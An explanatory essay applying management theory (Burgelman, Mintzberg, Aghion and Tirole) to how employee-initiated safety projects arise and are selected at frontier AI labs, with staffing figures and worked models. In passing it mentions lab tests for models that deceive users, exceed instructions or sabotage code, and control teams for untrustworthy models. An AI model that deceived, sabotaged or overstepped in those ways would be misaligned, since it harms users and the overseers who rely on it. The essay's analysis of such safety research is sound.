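# How employee initiative shapes the safety work of frontier AI labs

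## What counts as bottom-up safety work?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three pay people to do safety work, which is research, engineering and policy work meant to keep AI models from causing serious harm. This includes alignment work, which tries to make models pursue the aims their developers intended. Much safety work starts with management, which sets a goal, funds a team and assigns tasks. Some starts with an employee who decides that a problem needs attention and begins working on it, and people usually call this work "bottom-up". Management scholars have studied the same thing in older industries since at least the early 1980s, when Robert Burgelman of Stanford described how large companies end up in businesses that their executives never planned to enter.

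### How a lab builds and releases a model

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, engineers run huge amounts of text, code and images through a neural network and gradually adjust it until it predicts that material well. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is an unreliable assistant. In post-training, staff turn it into a product by collecting examples of good answers, setting tasks that a program can grade, and rewarding outputs that human or AI graders prefer. Models mostly learn to follow instructions, use tools and decline some requests during this second stage.

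Labs also test their models. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as how much a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. Others put the model in situations where it could deceive its users or exceed its instructions, and record what it does. Before a launch, senior staff review the findings, choose safeguards (commonly a separate program that screens requests and answers) and decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. After a release, other employees watch for misuse.

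Safety work can enter at any of these points. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), briefly describes what it has to achieve. Preventing people from misusing a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards and how developers test them. Keeping control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

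The labs divide these jobs among many teams. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists thirteen at Anthropic, including an interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, and a control team, which looks for ways to get useful work safely out of a model that may be untrustworthy. At Google DeepMind, one team handles dangerous-capability tests, threat models and the lab's safety framework, meaning its published policy on what to test for and which safeguards the results require. Meta described safety as "integrated into" its capabilities research, which makes its safety staff nearly impossible to count.

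These arrangements change quickly. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, was on the 2025 list. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it remains. Also in 2026, OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the former head of alignment, whom it promoted to a vice-presidency covering research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change was meant to bring safety into decisions about models, products and releases earlier and more directly (苗, 2026, *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*).

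Chen's reason points to a safety project's need for a place in the release process, which a newcomer might overlook. Even an excellent new test or training method won't make users safer until someone with authority over a training run or a launch adopts it. More obviously, a project also needs staff time, compute and access to models. Compute is the processing power that labs use to train, test and run models, and they ration it among teams. The access is often to unreleased models and sometimes includes their internals, and labs restrict it tightly, even for their own employees.

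Staff time may be getting less scarce. International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26% of the company's measured AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though humans were involved in all of it. If one engineer with a set of AI agents can now build what used to take a small team, starting an unplanned project takes less staff time. Compute and the attention of the people who run launches would then be the scarce resources. This is an inference from the trend, and Anthropic's numbers cover research and development in general, with no separate figure for safety.

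### How many people work on it

The most recent public count is from a March 2026 newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), which calls its figures a rough estimate. Mentat's unsigned summary, *Safety's rounding error*, reports that about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or 3.4%. Mentat puts OpenAI at roughly 200 people and xAI at two or three. Arb Research's 2025 figures are in the same range, from under 5% of staff at the highest of five labs to under 1% at the lowest.

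So "low single digits" is a fair summary, but the decimal should not be relied on. Olson's method is undisclosed, and counts may differ in whether they include alignment research, policy or the policing of user accounts. The choice of definition can matter more than any other factor. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents, spread across the post-training teams of most labs, work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means routinely adjusting a model to produce better outputs. That group alone is larger than Olson's entire count. Whether this is safety work or product work is a matter of judgement, since the same training that makes a model less harmful also makes it more pleasant to use.

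Safety staff can also become a smaller share of a lab's workforce because other teams grow faster. The research group Epoch AI found that in one year sales and related jobs went from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. An imaginary lab with 100 safety staff among 2,500 employees has a safety share of 4%. If it hires 25 more safety researchers and 1,475 other people, mostly to sell and support its products, that share drops to about 3.1%, even though the safety team has grown by a quarter.

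Compute gives a different measure of safety work. Anthropic published its own allocation in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic argues for tracking compute because it shows where developers put their effort and outsiders can verify it more easily than most inputs, Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But a week is a short sample, and Anthropic cautions in 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that safety research usually needs far less compute than frontier training, so a small share of compute does not mean an equally small share of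 effort.

Counting publications does not seem to solve these problems, because it would overstate safety's share of labs' research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* set out to make such a count in January 2026. A commenter there objected that labs rarely publish research that improves their best models, while many still publish safety work that has commercial uses.

All of these numbers measure how much safety work a lab pays for, not where that work comes from. Olson's 373 people hold jobs that management chose to create, and the total would be the same whether those people followed detailed orders or picked every project themselves.

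### Induced work, delegated choice and autonomous initiative

Burgelman distinguishes induced work from autonomous initiative. Induced work follows from a company's existing strategy, and management assigns it, budgets for it or requires it. Autonomous initiative is work that employees start outside that strategy. His full model also explains how an autonomous project can become official strategy. Describing research organisations requires a third category between these two, delegated choice, which is work that employees choose for themselves within a mandate management has already given their team.

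Three invented cases show the difference.

- Induced work: a lab's safety framework requires a test for help with biological weapons before every launch, and a manager gives an engineer six weeks to build it. The engineer may show great ingenuity, but the task came from the plan.
- Delegated choice: a lab funds six people to study the internals of its models. One of them decides to spend the spring looking for signs of deception instead of continuing a colleague's work on memory, and tells only the team lead.
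- Autonomous initiative: an engineer whose job is to make a chatbot respond faster notices in the logs that the model agrees with whatever distressed users tell it. She builds a test in the evenings, runs it on idle machines and takes the results to the head of product. No budget, team goal or policy called for any of this.

A workable test is how much of the work management could predict from its own plans. Management would expect the biological-weapons test specifically. It would also expect somebody on the interpretability team to be doing interpretability, but wouldn't know the topic. It would not expect the engineer's project at all.

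The middle category matters because so much safety research falls into it and because it is easy to mistake for rebellion. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". OpenAI still hired those researchers, placed them in teams and decides how much compute each team gets, so Altman's description fits a lab with a great deal of delegated choice and hardly any autonomous initiative. When managers know they cannot predict which research will succeed, their strategy is to let researchers choose, and a researcher who picks a topic inside a funded safety team is carrying out that strategy.

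Counting delegated choice as autonomous initiative therefore exaggerates how much safety work happens despite the plan, while counting it as induced work credits executives with topics they never thought of. The distinction also affects how a lab can encourage each kind of work. A lab that wants more delegated choice can fund more teams and give them looser mandates. If it wants more autonomous initiative, it has to leave free time in the schedules of people who do not work on safety and give them access to the models and data.

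Not everything a safety team member does is delegated. An interpretability researcher who drafts a new rule for approving launches, for example, is working outside their mandate. Employee pressure also does not always involve a project. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes researchers at OpenAI who say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. A spokesperson credited the change mainly to what the company was seeing in its own technology. Whether or not the researchers caused the change, they were doing what management scholars call issue selling, which means trying to get senior managers to attend to a problem. Issue selling can lead to safety work, but nobody in Curi's account built or tested anything. The influence Curi describes also depends on belonging to a small elite whose skills are scarce, some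 with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an engineer with an evening project does not have that leverage.

### Who proposed it, who paid, who approved, who can stop it

Even with these categories, "bottom-up" combines four questions whose answers can differ. The first three rows of the table are the invented cases above. The last row adds a case in which a co-founder sketches a safety rule on a whiteboard one weekend and asks two colleagues to try it on Monday.

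| Case | Who proposed it? | Who paid? | Who approved it? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required weapons test | Management | The lab, from a planned budget | Management, in advance | Top management, by changing or breaking its own policy |
| Topic inside the interpretability team | The researcher | The lab, from the team's existing budget | The team lead, under a general mandate | The team lead, or whoever controls the team's compute |
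| Engineer's evening test | The engineer | The engineer in free time, the lab in idle machines | Nobody at first | Her manager, or anyone who controls access to the logs |
| Co-founder's whiteboard rule | The co-founder | The lab, on the co-founder's word | The co-founder | The co-founder's peers, or the board |

The co-founder's rule and the engineer's test both began with a couple of enthusiastic people trying something before anyone wrote a plan, and neither went through a committee. But the co-founder could propose, fund and approve the idea in one conversation, while the engineer could only propose. Informality is therefore weak evidence of who holds power, especially in a young company where nearly everything is informal. Founders can hold far more power than employees even after a company has grown large. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*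 (2026), the seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to stockholders, although a separate trust elects the majority of the board.

The same filing commits Anthropic to the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That mission is broad enough to cover almost any safety project, so a project can serve it and still fall outside company strategy. Burgelman uses "strategy" more narrowly, to mean the lines of work that management has recognised and is prepared to back. Suppose a lab founded for safety has put its money into interpretability, and a product engineer there begins testing whether models sabotage the code they write. The project serves the mission but is unplanned. Colleagues may be quicker to sympathise than they would be elsewhere, but the engineer still has to find the compute.

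The power to stop a project tends to get the least attention, perhaps because managers seldom need to use it openly. They can instead decline a request for compute, withdraw access to a model, or move the person to more urgent work. A reorganisation like OpenAI's in 2026 can change who approves a project and who can end it without affecting anyone's freedom to propose one. Employers can also fire people. Curi reports that OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and interprets the firings as a sign that the company limits how much dissent it will tolerate.

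### What safety could gain or lose

The fair way to judge whether employee-initiated work helps or hurts safety is to compare it with what the same people would achieve with the same compute under an assigned plan. This also requires deciding which work counts as bottom-up.

Employee initiative most easily increases the number of ideas a lab tries. Fifty researchers who choose their own projects will almost certainly try more things than fifty who work from a list, though several may try the same thing, and dull but necessary jobs may find no volunteers. Whether the ideas are better is a separate question, which can be asked about the typical project or the best one. The typical project can get worse while the best one gets better, since a lab that lets people take risks may collect many failures and one result that no planner would have funded. An idea has been put to use when it has changed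 how a lab trains, tests or releases a model. Assigned projects start with an advantage here, because someone in authority already wants the result.

All of this work aims to lower risk, but that is the hardest result to observe. Nobody has seen the worst harms that safety teams try to prevent, so we can't check whether more projects lead to fewer disasters. Using a safety technique also doesn't guarantee lower risk. If the technique makes a model better behaved, the lab may release the model sooner or give it more freedom, which would offset some of the safety gained. The benefit of a project also depends on what would have happened without the employee's initiative. If management would have assigned the same project six months later, the employee who started it early gained the lab six months, which could be very valuable just before a major launch but worth little at other times.

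## How does an unplanned project become company strategy?

Robert Burgelman's theory began with fieldwork for a doctorate at Columbia Business School in the 1970s. He studied a large, diversified American technology company that had set up a new-venture division, a department for building businesses outside its existing lines. He interviewed 61 employees about six projects and pieced together each project's history. Burgelman (2015) recalls in *Unplugged* that he then followed the projects for almost a year. He published the main results in 1983.

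Burgelman and Sayles (1986), in *Inside Corporate Innovation*, studied what they call a "most difficult case". The company was not in trouble, but most of its experience was in routine mass production and commodity marketing, and its ventures took it into industries where that know-how was little help. They found that failure was more likely than success, because dozens of events had to go right and come together at the right time. Lesner (2015), in *Inside Corporate Entrepreneurship*, places the study at Intel, but the company was of an older kind.

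### From an idea to official strategy

Burgelman's model has four processes. Definition and impetus push a project forward, while structural context and strategic context determine whether the rest of the company lets it continue.

Researchers and first-line managers carry out definition. Someone connects a technical possibility with a need, then works out a product or system that would meet it. A champion, who may be the same person, looks for the first money and staff. Managers usually want evidence before they pay, but producing evidence costs money, so champions borrow equipment and hours from other work. If they can't borrow enough, the idea goes no further.

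Impetus is the stage at which a project starts to grow. For a commercial venture, this means getting a first product onto the market and using its sales to argue for more resources. Middle managers matter most at this stage. Lesner explains that they stake their reputations and careers on the venture while gradually building a wider plan around it. Burgelman found that management often neglected the administrative side of ventures during this period, which left them poorly prepared to run as permanent businesses.

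Structural context is the set of budgets, reporting lines, rewards and approval rules that management uses to select projects. *Strategy Is Destiny*, Burgelman's 2002 book on Intel, also includes recruitment and company culture. Top management uses these arrangements to keep everyone's work consistent with the current strategy, so they can leave a project that the strategy doesn't mention without resources, even if no executive dislikes it.

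Strategic context offers a way around those rules. Middle and senior managers try to persuade top management that the project belongs in the company's future. They define the new field it would open and point to its results so far. If they succeed, top management rewrites the official strategy to cover something the company is already doing, which Burgelman calls "retroactive rationalizing". He thinks the hardest problem for an autonomous initiative is settling whether it belongs in the strategy.

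| Process | Who mainly acts | What has to happen | How a project can die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Researchers and first-line managers | Someone links a technique to a need and finds initial resources | The champion can't pay for a demonstration |
| Impetus | Champions and middle managers | Early results attract more staff and money | Growth stalls, or no middle manager will take the risk |
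| Structural context | Top management, through rules and budgets | The project survives rules written for other work | Routine budgeting starves it |
| Strategic context | Middle and senior managers, with top management | Top management changes the strategy to include it | Nobody with access to top management argues for it |

The four processes run at the same time, so the rows are not a strict sequence. For the imaginary engineer who spends her evenings testing whether a chatbot agrees with distressed users, the test is the definition. It gains impetus if the head of product lends her two colleagues and some compute. Meanwhile, the launch calendar and the bonus scheme may both favour making the chatbot faster, and the test could easily be abandoned without anyone rejecting it. To last long, it needs a senior manager to convince the executives that the lab should check every model for this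 behaviour. Once they agree, the next person who builds such a test is doing induced work.

A project can therefore succeed technically and still disappear. Burgelman's 1984 article *Managing the Internal Corporate Venturing Process* describes the vicious circles that typically develop around new ventures. They get worse when a venture's place in the strategy is uncertain and when the structural context creates "perverse selective pressures". A bonus for early sales, for example, would favour a venture that sells quickly over one that would be worth more in ten years.

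Employees also watch what happens to other people's projects. According to Burgelman, their willingness to start something outside the strategy depends partly on how likely they think top management is to adopt it eventually. A lab could therefore discourage unplanned work without prohibiting it, by letting two or three good projects lapse where other staff can see.

### Two sources of strategy

The historian Alfred Chandler had famously argued that "structure follows strategy", meaning that executives choose a direction and then build an organisation to pursue it. The company Burgelman studied had partly done the reverse. He recalls that ventures had already started in several divisions, and that management created the new-venture division to deal with them before settling on diversification as its strategy.

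In the model Burgelman (1983) presents in *A Model of the Interaction of Strategic Behavior, Corporate Context*, a company's current strategy induces some behaviour, and changes in strategy follow other, autonomous behaviour. The official strategy is thus partly a record of past projects that worked. Burgelman describes it as top management's theory of why the company has succeeded. This helps explain why executives may resist a good project in good faith, since it conflicts with their best account of their own success.

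*Corporate Entrepreneurship and Strategic Management*, another of Burgelman's 1983 papers, argues that companies need both diversity and order. Diversity comes mainly from employees at the operating level, and order from the strategy that management imposes. By 1991 he had restated the whole theory in evolutionary terms:

- Variation is the supply of different projects, both induced and autonomous.
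- Selection is the internal competition for money and attention, which the structural and strategic contexts shape.
- Retention is what lasts, including the projects that grow and the lessons that management writes into its strategy.

Induced work reduces variation because it repeats and improves what the company already understands, while autonomous work increases variation. Burgelman compares induced work to an organism's genetic inheritance and autonomous work to mutation. Most autonomous projects, like most mutations, don't survive. He acknowledges that the comparison fails in one respect, because unplanned projects grow out of skills the company already has and so are hard to predict but not random. At a frontier lab, machine-learning engineers working unprompted will probably produce many new tests and training methods but few proposals about physical security or corporate law, even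 if the lab needs those more.

Autonomous projects also carry risks. Too many of them spread resources thinly, and people whose projects get no support may leave and take their skills with them. Burgelman considers it most dangerous when a new line of work undermines the company's existing position without providing an equally secure one.

### How Intel left the memory business

Burgelman's best-known example is Intel, founded in 1968 to make semiconductor memory. In 1970 it launched the first commercially successful dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chip, which holds the data a computer is working on. The microprocessor, a general-purpose chip that carries out a computer's instructions, began as a side project. In 1969 a Japanese calculator maker, Busicom, ordered a set of custom chips, and Intel's engineers proposed a programmable one instead. In Burgelman's terms, the microprocessor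 was an autonomous variation, because nobody had planned to make Intel a microprocessor company.

For years, Intel's unplanned project didn't look like company strategy. Andy Grove, who later became chief executive, recalled in a passage reproduced by Commoncog that ten years into the business "Intel still stood for memories". But Japanese manufacturers were getting better at making memory chips. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, attributes their lead to more automated factories and tighter process control, which gave them fewer defective chips per wafer and lower costs.

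Factories make many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and a factory can start only a limited number of wafers a week. Burgelman's research on the exit found that Intel divided this capacity among its products by favouring whatever earned the highest margin per wafer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wafer of memory chips earns $500 and a wafer of microprocessors earns $2,000. Switching 100 of a factory's 1,000 weekly wafers from memory to microprocessors would add $150,000 a week. A production planner could make that switch, and repeat it the following month, without any opinion about Intel's future.

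Intel's planners repeatedly shifted factory capacity from memory to microprocessors as memory prices fell and demand for microprocessors grew. Top management still regarded memory as the core of the company and kept paying for memory research. Grove later described asking Gordon Moore, then the chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered that he would get Intel out of memories. By the time they made the decision in 1985, much of the production had already moved. The decision was still painful for a company that had historically seen itself as "the DRAM company" (Burgelman, 1991, *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*).

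Executives also contributed by letting the margin rule operate when they could have overridden it to protect the product they loved. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* asks students to consider top management's capacity for "strategic recognition", which here means seeing what the company had already become and committing to it. Rumelt notes that this was easier because microprocessors were already profitable and growing.

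The rule also worked because margin per wafer was a fair, if short-sighted, guide to which chips customers wanted and Intel could make well. With a worse measure, the same process would have moved Intel just as steadily in the wrong direction.

### Loosening and tightening control

Burgelman and Grove (2007) later turned this history into advice in *Let Chaos Reign, Then Rein in Chaos*. They propose that a company's long-term survival depends on matching cycles of autonomous and induced work to the kind of change it faces. When managers no longer understand where the industry is going, they should tolerate many competing experiments, including some that contradict the official strategy. Once one direction looks strong, they should commit to it, cut the alternatives and get everyone working on the same plan. Then they should be ready to loosen control again, with some autonomous and some induced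 work continuing throughout.

Intel went through something like this cycle. Burgelman describes its first period as an "internal ecology", in which many new businesses grew out of its semiconductor skills and competed for resources. Under Grove, it came close to the textbook picture of a leader who sets a direction that the organisation follows. This brought enormous success in microprocessors, followed by inertia. When Craig Barrett succeeded Grove, the company was still very good at microprocessors but was struggling to find another business.

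It is hard to know when to switch. Burgelman and Grove leave that decision to "alert strategic leadership", which is sensible but hard to test. If a company survives, one can always say that its leaders switched in time, and if it fails, that they weren't alert enough.

Companies often loosen and tighten control for reasons that have little to do with the state of knowledge. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Internal Corporate Venturing Cycles* argues that, without proper management, commitment to new ventures tends to rise and fall with spare money and the growth prospects of the main business. Lucent, the American telecoms manufacturer, won praise for its New Ventures Group in January 2000 but sold 80% of its interest in the group in 2002, after the telecoms downturn. An earlier survey of 18 new-venture divisions, which Burgelman and Sayles cite, found that nine had stopped operating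 by 1976, after an average life of four years. A lab that allows unplanned safety projects whenever it has idle compute is following this pattern rather than Burgelman and Grove's advice. Compute is likely to be scarcest just before a major launch, when a new safety test might matter most.

### Emergent strategy and the intrapreneur

The Canadian management scholar Henry Mintzberg defined strategy as a pattern in what an organisation does, whether or not anyone planned it. In *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (1985), he and James Waters call a strategy deliberate to the extent that the organisation carried out what its leaders intended, and emergent to the extent that a pattern formed without such an intention or despite one. Real strategies nearly always fall between the two.

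The term "emergent strategy" applies to a whole company, while "autonomous initiative" applies to the employees within it. A project the company didn't plan is usually deliberate for the employee who started it. Burgelman explains that a strategy that looks emergent for the whole company often began with deliberate actions by leaders lower down. Mintzberg and Waters identify the pattern after it has formed, whereas Burgelman tries to explain who produced it and how top management came to accept it.

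Mintzberg and Waters describe strategies that fall between planned and unplanned. Two of their eight types come close to delegated choice. In an "umbrella" strategy, leaders set broad boundaries and let others decide what to do within them. In a "process" strategy, leaders control matters such as hiring and structure, and leave the content of the work to the people they hire. A lab that funds an interpretability team, recruits good researchers and lets them choose their topics is using both strategies.

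The other idea is the intrapreneur, an employee who behaves like an entrepreneur inside an existing organisation. The American consultants Gifford and Elizabeth Pinchot developed it in a 1978 paper on "intra-corporate entrepreneurship", and Gifford Pinchot's book *Intrapreneuring* (1985) made the word popular. Pinchot focused on the individual. His advice to intrapreneurs included keeping their work quiet for as long as possible, asking for forgiveness rather than permission, and coming to work each day willing to be fired. He wanted companies to let successful intrapreneurs earn "intracapital", a budget they could spend on new ideas without seeking approval each time.

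Pinchot's advice is mainly about definition, the stage at which one stubborn person can make the most difference. It helps less with the later stages, when a project depends on other people's budgets and on managers willing to argue for it. Burgelman and Sayles were sceptical of "quick fixes" and found that calling for more entrepreneurship from employees could not by itself meet the challenge of innovation. Some of the advice is also riskier at frontier labs. An engineer who secretly borrows a lathe risks little besides her job, but secretly copying an unreleased model or reading users' private conversations could cause the sort of harm that safety work is supposed to prevent. Intracapital seems a better idea for labs to adopt, since a small compute budget that needs no approval would help with definition without encouraging anyone to evade security.

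### How well does the theory hold up?

The evidence is detailed but narrow. Six projects in one company can show how a process works and where it can break down, but not how often unplanned projects succeed or whether companies that permit more of them do better. The second question requires statistical evidence on autonomy, which is a separate literature. The research on Intel covers many years, but Intel is still one company, and researchers took an interest in it partly because it survived. A case in which planners quietly moved a company's factories towards a product that then failed would be much less famous.

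*Raising Radicals*, a larger study, examined 136 internal ventures at large American companies to see what kind of champion was behind the most innovative ones. The prevailing theory predicted that champions would come from lower in the company. The study found support for this, but also for champions at the top and for "dual-role" champions, who both promoted a venture and sponsored it. Top managers tended to step in when a venture was expensive, visible or a new direction for the company. Dual-role champions appeared when an idea was highly uncertain but not driven by technology.

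Lesner similarly argues that the theory underrates top managers, who may start projects themselves and sometimes have better information than anyone below them. Steve Jobs, for example, worked directly with the iPod team on design and functions. In a crisis or a very fast market, there may also be no time to build support level by level. This is a fair criticism of the early papers, but by 2002 Burgelman was writing that top management drives most initiatives and leaders elsewhere in the company drive others. In his later work, the bottom-up process is therefore a source of unexpected strategy rather than of most strategy.

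Lesner also objects that the line between induced and autonomous work is less clear than the theory assumes. Lower-level managers often understand a strategy differently from the executives who wrote it. A researcher may believe that her project follows from the lab's mission while her director regards it as a distraction, and no document will settle who is right. The line can also move after the fact. If top management rewrites the strategy to include a project, everyone involved may soon remember the project as part of the original plan.

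A later refinement, which Burgelman has welcomed, comes from Laurent Mirabeau and Steve Maguire's 2014 study of a large telecommunications company. They showed how successful autonomous projects became the basis of emergent strategy. Champions would, for example, present a project as consistent with the existing strategy, so whether it counted as "inside" or "outside" depended partly on their persuasion. Mirabeau and Maguire called autonomous behaviour that fails and vanishes "ephemeral". Such projects rarely appear in official histories, which makes unplanned work look more successful than it is. For a frontier lab, the best evidence of where a programme came from would be dated documents. A proposal written before management had a policy on the subject is stronger evidence than an executive's or employee's recollection five years later.

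### Safety work has no clear market test

The most serious problem in applying the theory to safety is that Burgelman's ventures had to sell something. Sales gave a venture impetus because they brought in money and made its supporters look sensible. They also gave top management a reason to change the strategy. Burgelman writes that top management can legitimately change it only once it is reasonably certain that an autonomous initiative is viable. Even in business this can take years. One study that Burgelman and Sayles cite found that new ventures took 10 to 12 years on average to match the returns of mature businesses, but managers could at least measure those returns.

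A safety project has no such number, since success means that something bad didn't happen. Intel's rule worked for the microprocessor only because people were buying it. Suppose a lab applied the rule to compute, and an hour on a cluster earned $3 when it served customers and nothing when a researcher used it to study deception. The researcher would never get any hours, however valuable the research was.

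Customers want models that follow instructions, don't invent facts and don't embarrass them, so a safety technique that helps with any of these can gain impetus much as a product does. The theory would therefore predict that labs readily adopt safety work that also improves the product and neglect work on rare or future dangers. Customers today have little reason to ask for protection against a failure that no model has yet shown. Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower found a similar pattern in other industries, where established companies underfunded new technologies that their main customers had no use for. Lesner concludes that top management has to intervene directly in such cases.

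One reply is that selection doesn't strictly require a market. Burgelman himself lists government regulation among the outside forces that can shape an industry. A lab could also select safety projects by test results, the opinion of other researchers, the demands of its safety framework or the lessons of past accidents. Each of these would let the four processes run, and none is as hard to argue with as a sale:

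- A test score can improve while the danger stays the same, particularly if developers train the model to do well on the test.
- Researchers may favour problems that are interesting or easy to publish.
- A framework can only require work on dangers that somebody has already recognised.
- Accidents are persuasive, but for the worst harms the first one would come too late.

Lesner's dissertation includes a case that may be closer to safety work than Intel's. With two co-authors, she studied how sustainability became part of strategy at a company they call Alpha Group. They attribute the initiative's survival largely to legitimacy, meaning its acceptance as a proper thing for the company to do. They also suggest that its supporters could change the conditions under which the company allocated resources, as well as sell the idea to their superiors. Safety advocates can plausibly do the same,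 for instance by getting a new kind of test onto the launch checklist. But a project can win acceptance without reducing any risk. Without a better way to select projects, a lab could go through Burgelman's whole process and end up with the ones whose champions were most persuasive.

Drawing on other researchers' work, Burgelman also warns that a company may weaken itself if it shields some of its businesses from the competition that independent companies face. That warning needs rethinking for safety research, which a fixed share of compute shields in this way. Intel was right to let memory chips compete for factory space because customers could judge chips, but customers can't judge whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation nobody has tested. Making safety research compete for revenue would probably end it without showing the lab whether it was worth doing.

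## When does freedom to choose projects produce better work?

If a lab can't use sales to decide which safety projects to keep, someone has to use their judgement. Managers usually know more about the budget, the launch schedule and what other teams are doing, while researchers usually know more about whether a particular idea would work and tend to work harder on their own ideas. Economists have built simple models of this trade-off, and other researchers have studied what happened when biologists and corporate engineers had more freedom, or took it without asking. None of these studies took place at a frontier lab or measured safety, so applying them to safety research takes some care.

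### The right to decide and the power to decide

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A research director may have the right to reject any proposal but no time to read every proposal properly. A project she picked blindly would probably be worse than the team's choice, so she approves whatever the team suggests, which gives the team the real authority.

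Their model has one manager and one researcher, who can carry out at most one project between them. The candidate projects all look alike until somebody investigates, and some are bad enough that doing nothing beats choosing at random. Four quantities matter:

- E is the probability that management finds out what each project is worth.
- e is the probability that the researcher finds out. It stands for the researcher's effort, since a higher e takes more work.
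- α is the share of the company's best possible payoff that it receives, on average, from the researcher's favourite project.
- β is the share of the researcher's best possible payoff that the researcher receives, on average, from management's favourite project.

If α is 1, the researcher's favourite project is always as good for the company as management's favourite. If β is low, the researcher expects to dislike the project management picks.

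Suppose that management decides, and that the best possible payoff is 1 for each side. If management is informed, it picks its own favourite project. If it isn't, it approves the researcher's proposal, if there is one. The company's expected payoff is therefore E + (1 − E)eα, and the researcher's is Eβ + (1 − E)e, minus the disutility of the effort.

If the researcher decides instead, they take their own favourite project when informed, and management's suggestion matters only when the researcher has found nothing. The company can then expect eα + (1 − e)E, and the researcher e + (1 − e)Eβ, again minus the cost of effort.

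Suppose an effort of e subtracts e²/2 from the researcher's payoff, so that each extra bit subtracts more than the last, and set E at 0.6 and β at 0.5. When management decides, the researcher's findings matter only in the 40% of cases where management is uninformed. The researcher therefore stops at an effort of 0.4, because a little more work would subtract more than it is likely to add. When the researcher decides, finding a favourite project adds 1 to their payoff, instead of the 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) they could expect from leaving the choice to management. Because the gain from finding one is 0.7, the researcher raises their effort to 0.7.

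The company's payoff is 0.6 + 0.16α if management decides and 0.18 + 0.7α if the researcher does, so delegation is better for the company only when α is above about 0.78. With an α of 0.9, delegation raises the company's payoff from 0.74 to 0.81. With an α of 0.5, delegation lowers it from 0.68 to 0.53, even though the researcher works much harder. Under delegation, management can't overrule the researcher when it knows of a better project, and that loss outweighs the extra effort unless the two sides mostly want the same things.

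Changing the assumptions moves the threshold:

| Situation | E | β | Effort if management decides | Effort if the researcher decides | Delegation pays if α exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Management knows little | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Management knows a lot | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| The researcher likes management's choices | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

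The second and third rows are intuitive. Aghion and Tirole expect companies to keep control of the activities they know best from experience and to delegate more where they know little. The last row is more surprising. A company gains less from delegating when its researchers trust management's taste, because they then have little reason to work harder when they choose their own projects.

Fixing E simplifies the arithmetic, but in the full model management also chooses how hard to investigate. It investigates more when it has more at stake, which discourages the researcher, and less after it delegates the decision. Delegation therefore saves managers' time but makes them less able to offer a good suggestion.

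All these payoffs are the company's. The model doesn't score safety separately, but such a score is easy to add. When α is 0.5, delegation lowers the company's expected payoff by 0.15. Suppose that the researcher's favourite project is worth 1 to safety and management's favourite only 0.2, perhaps because management prefers projects that also improve the product. Delegation then raises the expected safety value from 0.28 to 0.74, although the company has good reason to reject it.

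Delegation can just as easily reduce the safety benefit. If the researcher likes an elegant puzzle with a safety value of 0.2, and management wants a dull test with a value of 1, delegation cuts the expected benefit from 0.63 to 0.32. A safety argument for research freedom therefore needs evidence about which projects researchers would choose, not just evidence that they would work harder or that the company is commercially motivated.

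### Freedom that managers can take back

Researchers can have real authority without formal delegation. Aghion and Tirole show that this authority grows when a manager supervises many people, when a decision is urgent, or when the manager has a reputation for overruling staff only on important matters. In their model, the best-run company always overloads its managers somewhat. A manager may be tempted to break a promise not to interfere, but couldn't interfere much while supervising forty teams.

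They also describe "contingent delegation", in which an employee can start work without permission and management can stop it later, at some loss. This encourages more initiative than full control but less than full delegation. It seems well suited to small safety experiments, where a few weeks of unapproved work does little harm and a manager can judge an early result better than a proposal. It is poorly suited to irreversible actions, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because management can't undo them by withdrawing permission.

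Freedom doesn't always increase effort. Suppose a researcher already knows of a project they would enjoy but that would be bad for the company, and they prefer it to whatever management is likely to choose. With full freedom, they can start it without looking for anything better. Aghion and Tirole propose ruling out that project in advance, or keeping a veto in case it turns up. A lab could do the same by letting a safety team choose its own projects within a list of risks the lab considers serious.

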